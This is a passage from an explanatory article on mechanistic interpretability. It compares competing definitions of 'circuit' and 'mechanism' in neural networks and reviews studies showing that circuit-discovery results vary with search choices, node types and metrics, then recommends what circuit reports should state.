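| (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) |

No constant gives the right result in both rows, because the new values depend on what the neurons would have computed. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce "interventionals", which take the old mechanisms and return edited ones. This lets them treat a distributed feature almost like an ordinary variable.

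The drawback of the causal sense is that the number of mechanisms depends on the choice of variables. Take the AND that two layers compute jointly. If u is the first layer's contribution, v the second layer's and s their sum in the stream, there are three mechanisms:

- F_u(a, b) = 0.6 × ReLU(a + b − 1)
- F_v(a, b) = 0.4 × ReLU(a + b − 1)
- F_s(u, v) = u + v

A coarser model can leave out u and v, which Geiger and colleagues call marginalisation. It then has one mechanism for the AND, F_s(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1). The coarser and finer models are both correct. But Braun and colleagues hope for a decomposition that the network itself determines, so "we found one mechanism" is a stronger claim in their sense than in the causal one.

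### "Mechanistic" has drifted too

The adjective in the field's own name is no more stable. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms
- any research that describes a model's internals
- work by a particular community, with roots in AI safety
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

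The causal use is close to the definition given by Geiger and colleagues, who respond directly to this paper and accept that causality is central to the field.

Some researchers want a stricter standard, under which an explanation must trace a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe apply this standard to a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Induction heads would be only one component of the explanation, which would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern of two tokens and how it gets from attending to earlier tokens to predicting "B". They add that few researchers have adopted this standard, and that it would exclude most early work in the field.

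The stricter standard conflicts with Braun and colleagues' reason for the renaming. They wanted a word for things that may be smaller than a circuit, but by this standard the best-known circuit in transformers is too small to be a mechanistic explanation.

Replacing "circuit" with "mechanism" is also a little awkward historically, because the two words entered the field together. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. The term first appeared publicly in the *Distill* articles on circuits. Before that, researchers in natural language processing had occasionally used "mechanisms" for the way a network implements an algorithm internally.

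### A circuit as the description of a mechanism

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues use both words but define them differently. A mechanism is the organisation of activations, units that represent things, or the transformations applied to them, that together produce some behaviour. A circuit is a graph that describes the mechanism.

In this usage, a graph of attention heads and a graph of features can be two circuits for the same mechanism. The survey allows for both kinds of circuit and distinguishes "capability circuit discovery", which looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour over a dataset, from "query-level circuit discovery", which traces how features lead to the output on one prompt.

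Hunt and colleagues make the same distinction in biology between a mechanism, which is a real, concrete thing, and a model of it. They also distinguish a model that only reproduces a phenomenon from one that reproduces it the way nature does. In interpretability, the transcoder that used a lookup table is an example of the first kind. It gave all the right answers, but the network computed them in two steps. The transcoder contains a circuit, but that circuit doesn't describe the network's mechanism.

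It is best to use "circuit" for the graph a researcher draws and "mechanism" for the computation the network performs, because a circuit can then be wrong. If "mechanism" replaces "circuit", it is harder to say that a graph reproduces the behaviour but misrepresents the computation. Parameter components, which come from an optimisation with adjustable penalties, may also fail to match the network's real parts.

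The survey defines "mechanism" loosely enough that an arrangement of activations can qualify without any account of what transforms them. The definition also requires a mechanism to produce a particular behaviour, so a parameter component that helps with thousands of unrelated predictions fits it only awkwardly.

### The best case for requiring several layers

There is a reasonable argument for the cross-layer restriction, although nobody seems to have defended it in print. Heads in the same attention layer work in parallel, so none can use another's output. An edge between two heads therefore always runs from an earlier layer to a later one. If a circuit's parts must act on one another, a circuit of heads has to cross layers.

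Reserving "circuit" for computations that span layers, and using "head" or "lookup" for the pieces, would also make the word more informative. Someone who studies each layer separately will miss what the layers do in combination. Induction is the standard example, because a one-layer model can't do it the same way a deeper model does.

Whether something is a circuit shouldn't depend on how one counts layers. For example, a head in layer 5 can feed an MLP neuron in layer 5. This pair crosses layers if one counts attention and MLP layers separately, but not if one treats both as part of layer 5.

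The restriction would also treat identical computations differently, since an AND would be a circuit if it were split between two layers but not if a single MLP layer computed it. Braun and colleagues want a way of finding parts that doesn't depend on how the network divides its algorithm among layers, although they admit that APD doesn't fully achieve this.

If "circuit" literally meant "cross-layer features", even a feature that one layer computes and the residual stream then carries unchanged would count as a circuit. The induction pair would not count, because its two heads handle different information and are not two stages of a single feature.

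### The best case for keeping "circuit"

"Circuit" is part of many established names, including "QK circuit", "induction circuit" and "circuit discovery". Replacing it would make new papers harder to connect to old ones, and readers would still have to learn both words.

Using "circuit" also lets readers ask what the nodes and edges are, because a circuit is a graph. The answer usually shows which kind of claim the researcher is making, and there is no such question to ask about a "mechanism". The formal definition of a circuit sets no minimum size, since a subgraph may consist of a single edge, so a researcher who worries that the word implies several moving parts can write "a circuit with one edge".

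None of this helps with objects that aren't graphs, such as vectors in weight space. Braun and colleagues sometimes call such a vector a circuit, which stretches the word more than calling a lookup a circuit does. "Parameter component" is a clearer term for it than "circuit" or "mechanism", because it describes the method's output without implying that the output is a real part of the algorithm.

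### Five cases

The table applies the main definitions to five cases. The carried feature is one that a layer writes to the residual stream and later layers do not change. The uninterpreted heads together reproduce a behaviour when run without the rest of the model, but nobody knows what any of them does.

| Definition | Single lookup | Induction pair | AND split over two layers | Carried feature | Uninterpreted heads |
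|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit: features joined by weights | poor fit | partly | yes | yes, a chain of copies | no |
| Circuit: QK or OV path of a head | yes | yes | no | no | yes, two per head |
| Circuit: components that a behaviour depends on | only as part of a head | yes | yes, two MLP layers | no | yes |
| Circuit: any structure that crosses layers | no | yes | yes | yes | if they are in several layers |
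| Circuit: one feature in several layers | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Circuit: graph that describes a mechanism | yes | yes | yes | doubtful | yes, but a poor description |
| Mechanism: part of the weights | yes | probably two | yes, one | no | not as a set |
| Mechanism: organised entities and activities | usually one activity | yes | yes | no | not established |
| Mechanism: function that sets a variable | yes | several | three, or one if merged | one per layer, or none if merged | at least one per head |

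No case gets the same answer under every definition. The split AND comes closest, since only one definition excludes it, but the number of things it counts as still depends on the definition. If mechanisms are counted as parts of the weights, the induction pair is probably two, because other parts of a model can also use what a previous-token head writes. The pair fits the 2020 definition only partly, because copying a token is an edge between two directions but matching a query with a key isn't.

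The definitions differ on whether carrying a feature unchanged from layer to layer counts as a mechanism, because only some of them require something to happen. The residual stream carries the feature by addition, without using any weights, so a parameter decomposition would find nothing that does the carrying. Machamer and colleagues define mechanisms as producing changes, and the feature doesn't change. In a causal model, each layer's copy of the feature has its own mechanism, F(x) = x, but merging the copies removes these mechanisms. A graph with one node per layer shows the feature as a chain of arrows, which can look like a computation.

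The choice of word changes the claim most for the uninterpreted heads. Wang and colleagues' definition lets a researcher call them a circuit if they are responsible for the behaviour. Calling them a mechanism in the philosophers' sense would require knowing what each head does and how the heads work together. Calling them a mechanism in the causal sense requires almost nothing, because some function determines each head's output, whether or not anyone understands that function.

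## How the definition affects what is identified and reported

Researchers who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether a set of heads is a circuit if they define the term differently. The definition a researcher uses also affects which heads they find, because it determines what they search for and when they stop.

### Two heads that do the same job

In this constructed example, a model completes the sentence about Mary and John with a logit difference of 4. Two attention heads, A and B, both copy "Mary" to the output. With either one disabled, the difference is 3.6, or 90% of the full score. With both disabled, it is 0. The heads found depend on the search:

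| Search | Heads found |
|---|---|
| The smallest set that keeps 90% of the score | A or B |
| Every head that costs at least 20% of the score when removed alone | neither |
| The smallest set whose removal reduces the score to 0 | both |

All of these are reasonable ways to look for a circuit. Even two researchers who both look for the smallest set of components could report circuits that have no components in common.

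Two heads, A and B, may implement one mechanism or two. If both pick out the name that occurs only once and write it along the same direction, a feature circuit could use a single node for what they write, and most people would say that the model has one mechanism and a spare copy of it. But if A picks out the name that occurs only once and B copies the name that comes first in the sentence, the model has two mechanisms that happen to give the same answer.

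The scores are the same in both cases, so a search based on scores can't tell them apart. Changing the prompt can reveal the difference. For example, if the sentence starts with "When John and Mary went to the store", a head that copies the first name will copy "John".

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Some tests would reject a circuit that contains only head A. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three that an ideal circuit should pass:

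- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other about half of the time. Head A scores 3.6 where the model scores 4, so the model always wins and the circuit fails.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Head B would still supply 90% of the score on each prompt, so the circuit fails again.
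- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should change the score more than removing an edge from a path that the researchers added at random.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model and ignores by how much. A circuit that loses by 0.01 on every prompt fails, while one that makes large errors in both directions can pass. The null hypothesis in all three tests is that the circuit is ideal, so passing means only that the researchers found no strong evidence against that hypothesis. A circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small.

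Shi and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier papers. The two synthetic circuits, which researchers had hard-coded into a model, matched the ideal well. The other four came from trained transformers, and none met every criterion, though all were far from random subnetworks. The induction circuit passed two of the three tests, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test. In two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges hardly affected how well they approximated the model, so the published versions were larger than necessary.

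### Circuits that barely overlap

Researchers often change a group of neurons, see the model's answer change, and present the group as part of the explanation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are needed. The experiment used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, "France" in this example.

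Across three small language models, this made the model rank the intermediate step above the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test every one. The smallest subset that changed the ranking had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it on its own, much like heads A and B.

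Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer, measured by logit difference, was lower. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a logit difference below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases above that. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, and identified the alternatives from logits without checking what text the model would generate.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for whole circuits that do the indirect-object task and overlap as little as possible. Each circuit was a set of edges that could do the task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one, they penalised the next search for reusing its edges. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Both circuits ranked the correct name above the other name on every test sentence.

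They conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task and that all of them are active in normal operation. Their results also allow another interpretation. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing. Yet the remaining edges included more than 90% of the second circuit, which had worked perfectly on its own. If the two circuits were independent, removing one should have left the other working. Either the 96 shared edges matter a lot, or some of the remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

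The shared edges seem to matter. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits from a series of searches, but those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and three of them were enough for 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues excluded these three edges, they couldn't find a circuit that exceeded 80% on the whole task. They could still find good circuits when they ran separate searches on sentences that name Mary first and sentences that name John first. They infer that no edge is indispensable, which is reasonable if the two word orders are separate tasks but less so if they are one task.

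The three edges also show that a high score can be weak evidence of how the full model works. They form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output. In this circuit, the head's queries and keys receive no input, so its attention can't depend on the words in the sentence. Wang and colleagues had classified the same head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. If it spreads its attention evenly over the sentence, it will lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, which favours "Mary". The three edges may therefore solve the task by counting names, although in the full model this head lowers the score of the right answer.

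The circuits vary partly because the metric is lenient. Accuracy here depends only on which of two names scores higher. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared a loss based on the task alone with one that also rewarded matching the model's predictions for all other tokens. The lowest overlap between two circuits for the indirect-object task was 6% with the first loss and 34% with the second, under which circuits can vary less because they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

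Even when a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour perfectly, it may not be the only possible explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced a model's behaviour with zero error. A single circuit also had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network perfectly when the researchers intervened on it.

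### Many circuits for one mechanism

Circuits with different edges may compute the same thing in the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The model should then predict the target, which induction heads can do.

The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data and added a mixed condition as a control. Running ACDC three times for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

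The circuits seemed at first to specialise, because in all five models two circuits from the same condition shared more edges than two from different conditions. The difference was small (38.5% against 36.6% in the largest model) but statistically reliable. Circuits for rare words were also bigger in the four larger models.

If this were real specialisation, the edges found only for rare words should mainly help with rare words. To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured accuracy in every condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in their own condition and by 73 in the others. Across the five models, the gain in the other conditions was 81 to 97% of the gain in the edges' own condition. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure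 and function "phantom specialization".

They also checked that their method could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers either to copy a word or to ignore the context and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six models that used different components for the two behaviours, the circuits differed in both structure and function. Without this check, the negative result for word frequency could have meant that the method never detects specialisation.

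Transfer between conditions shows that the circuits perform the same function, but the attention heads are better evidence that the circuits use the same mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the core that every condition shared. The models' weights also indicate that heads with this pattern read from previous-token heads more strongly than other heads in the same layers do.

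The evidence has some gaps. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the circuits. The pattern mostly reversed in a second task, on subject–verb agreement. They also didn't examine the features inside components, so the same heads could still use different features for rare and common words.

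### One circuit for several mechanisms

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) combined prompts from two unrelated tasks and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition, and the other was recalling which object is in which box after sentences such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C." The search used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

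| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks don't work on each other's prompts, but the combined circuit works on both. The combined circuit shares 28% of its edges with both separate circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the box circuit. It is essentially two circuits joined together, which can't be seen from its faithfulness score. GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B show the same pattern.

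A single task may involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing things like the syntax, the number of people or the kind of name. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Counting each model's pairs separately, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

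In the box task, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, in all nine pairs from a copying task, each circuit also worked on the other's prompts. This agrees with what Makou and colleagues found for a similar task.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. If a pair works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The 5% cut-off could also exclude edges that both variants use but that matter more for one of them. The amount of overlap doesn't show whether the mechanisms are separate, since the median was 55% for pairs that worked in one direction and 54% for pairs that worked in both.

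Rai and colleagues argue that researchers should look for mechanism-specific circuits instead of task-specific ones. A task-specific circuit covers the prompts that a person grouped together, while a mechanism-specific circuit should cover the prompts that the model processes in the same way, regardless of how a person would label them.

Finding those prompts is difficult. Rai and colleagues scored every edge on each prompt, grouped prompts with similar scores, and found a circuit for each group. This separated the tasks perfectly. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits had failed in both directions. In four of these pairs, the new circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs when the prompts were grouped randomly. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. They therefore treat the groups as hypotheses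 about mechanisms, which seems right.

### Components and neurons give opposite results

The type of node also affects the results. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five language models, first with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and then with individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes kept for at least half of the prompts.

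They asked how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, which measures consistency. To measure specificity, they asked how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit instead of another task's. With integrated gradients, the results were:

| Nodes | Consistency (median) | Specificity (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
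| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

A researcher who uses components as nodes would conclude that the model uses the same circuit for every prompt in a task, but that the circuit isn't specific to that task. Using neurons instead would lead them to conclude that the circuit varies between prompts but is specific to the task. Sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B gave results close to those for neurons, although Li and Subramani describe this test as preliminary.

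A model may use the same mechanism across prompts even when consistency among neurons is low. The models have hundreds of times more neurons than components, and different neurons may perform the same function on different prompts. Li and Subramani measured which neurons recur, but not whether the ones that change are interchangeable.

Two tasks can need the same MLP layer but use different connections to it, so components can have low specificity even when each task's circuit fails on the other task, as with addition and boxes. Li and Subramani removed whole components and found that many tasks need the same ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Rai and colleagues kept a small set of edges and found that the edges for one task were not enough for another.

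The scoring method affected which circuit was found more than the task did. Circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. When Li and Subramani found one circuit with integrated gradients and another with RelP for the same task, the overlap was 0.23.

### What a result can support

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers need to separate several questions, as neuroscientists have learned to do. These include whether a network represents some information, whether it uses that information, what role a component plays, and how the roles fit together. Evidence that answers one question may not answer the others.

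A causal claim about behaviour needs an intervention. If replacing a head's output changes the answer, the head matters for that answer, on those prompts and with that replacement, but this doesn't establish what the head does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region immediately disrupts the birds' singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits that receive signals from the region. Similarly, removing a head may mainly show how later layers react to an unusual input.

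**A claim about representation** needs evidence that a part's activity varies with the property in question. To claim that the model uses the property, a researcher also has to change this activity and see the expected effect. Yavuz shows how easily an ordinary ablation can mislead. In a small Qwen model choosing between two capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions, so a researcher could easily conclude that these neurons carry information about the capital.

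But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12. Setting them to zero had removed a constant that later layers depend on. The neurons were causally important, but there was no evidence that they represented anything about a particular question.

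**A claim about the weights** covers every input but describes only what could happen. Hu and colleagues' distinctions apply here too, although they don't treat weights separately. A large virtual weight between two heads shows that one can affect the other, but not that it does so on a given prompt. Patching, by contrast, measures effects only on the prompts tested, so a connection that has no effect on a thousand prompts may still have one on the next.

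A parameter decomposition involves two claims, that its parts add up to the model's weights and that particular parts causally matter for a given prompt.

### What a report should state

The choices made in finding a circuit can change even a very simple description of it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same tools would submit the same account. Mahale used the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, including the ablation, the metric, the threshold and the wording of the prompts. All the options came from published software, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance.

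Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread. The statements differed for 73% of circuit pairs. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers, and the next (28%) was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers.

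Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, since a third of the circuits had only ten edges. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, the statements differed 27% of the time. Random circuits of the same sizes differed 38% of the time, so the searches found some real structure. The study covers only one model and one task.

Mahale also reports that the circuits barely agreed in function. This seems to contradict "Many Circuits, One Mechanism" by Makou and colleagues, but both results may be right. Makou and colleagues used a single search method and varied only the words, and their circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Mahale's circuits had only ten edges and came from different metrics and ablations, so they were much less likely to be interchangeable.

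A reader therefore needs to know at least the following about a circuit:

| Item | What to state, and why |
|---|---|
| Nodes and edges | Their types, and whether the test kept only the chosen edges. Keeping every outgoing edge of the chosen components raised the accuracy of one shared core by 85 percentage points in Makou and colleagues' largest model. |
| Layers | Which ones the search covered. A search of late layers can't show that early layers are irrelevant. |
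| Prompts | How the researchers chose and varied them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, changing only the names altered which edges attribution patching selected. |
| Intervention | What replaced the removed values. At the same threshold, ACDC kept about 350 edges with values from other prompts and about 2,200 with zeros, again in Chen and colleagues' tests. |
| Metric | What the circuit had to reproduce. Of Mahale's seven choices, this one affected the final statement most. |
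| Threshold | The cut-off and the results for nearby values. Moving one step up or down changed circuit size two- to threefold in Makou and colleagues' study. |
| Unexplained error | How much of the model's performance is missing and, for a feature circuit, how much depends on error terms. |
| Alternatives | How many searches the researchers ran, how much the circuits overlapped, and whether each worked on the others' prompts. |

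Most papers already report several of these items. Alternative circuits are the easiest to leave out, because a search usually returns one circuit without showing whether others exist. Repeating the search can also improve the result. When Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that most of their searches had selected, accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

### One finding written three ways

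The copying result for Pythia-1.4B can be written as a component circuit, a feature circuit or a mechanism.

A component circuit consists of edges between the model's attention heads, MLP layers, input and output. On prompts that repeat five random words, ACDC kept about 2.8% of the 80,581 edges. It replaced the values on the other edges with values from prompts without the repetition, and used a KL divergence threshold of 0.00063. The circuits predicted the right word 88% of the time on average, and removing them reduced accuracy to below 1%. The circuits from three searches on the same kind of words had only 21 to 27% of their edges in common.

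In a feature-circuit description, the residual stream at the target word's position represents the previous word, and at the end of the prompt it represents the current word. A match between the two causes the model to copy the target word.

The circuit can be described as a mechanism in which some heads record the previous word at each position, and later heads find the position where that record matches the current word and copy the word at that position.

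These versions need different evidence. Makou and colleagues tested the component circuit directly, but their evidence for the mechanism, the heads' attention patterns and weights, is less direct. The feature circuit is a hypothesis, because they didn't identify the directions or latents that represent the previous word. Testing it would require changing only that information and checking whether the later heads attend somewhere else.

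| New result | Component circuit | Feature circuit | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another search finds different edges that work equally well | a second circuit | unchanged if the features are the same | unchanged |
| The earlier heads turn out to record something else | still valid | wrong | wrong |
| The later heads match the last two words, not just one | still valid | incomplete | right in outline |
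| The edges fail on ordinary English text | still valid for the original prompts | untested there | untested there |

The heads could realistically be matching two words, because these prompts can't rule it out. No word appears twice except in the repeated sequence, so matching one word or two leads to the same target. A better test would include a decoy, a second place where the last word occurs after a different word. A head that matches only one word would attend to both places, while a head that matches two would not attend to the decoy. The component circuit's accuracy on the original prompts would be 88% whether the heads match one word or two.
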